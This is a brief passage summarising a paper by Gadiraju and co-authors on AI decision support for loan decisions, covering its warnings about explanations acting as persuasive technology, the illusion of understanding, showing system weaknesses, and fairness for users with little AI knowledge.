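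In the loan paper, Gadiraju and his co-authors urge caution about AI decision support because it tends to work as a "persuasive technology". They argue that designers should deal with the illusion of understanding before making explanations more pleasant to use, and should show people a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. They also worry about fairness between users, since people who know little about AI or trust it quickly may benefit least from its advice.
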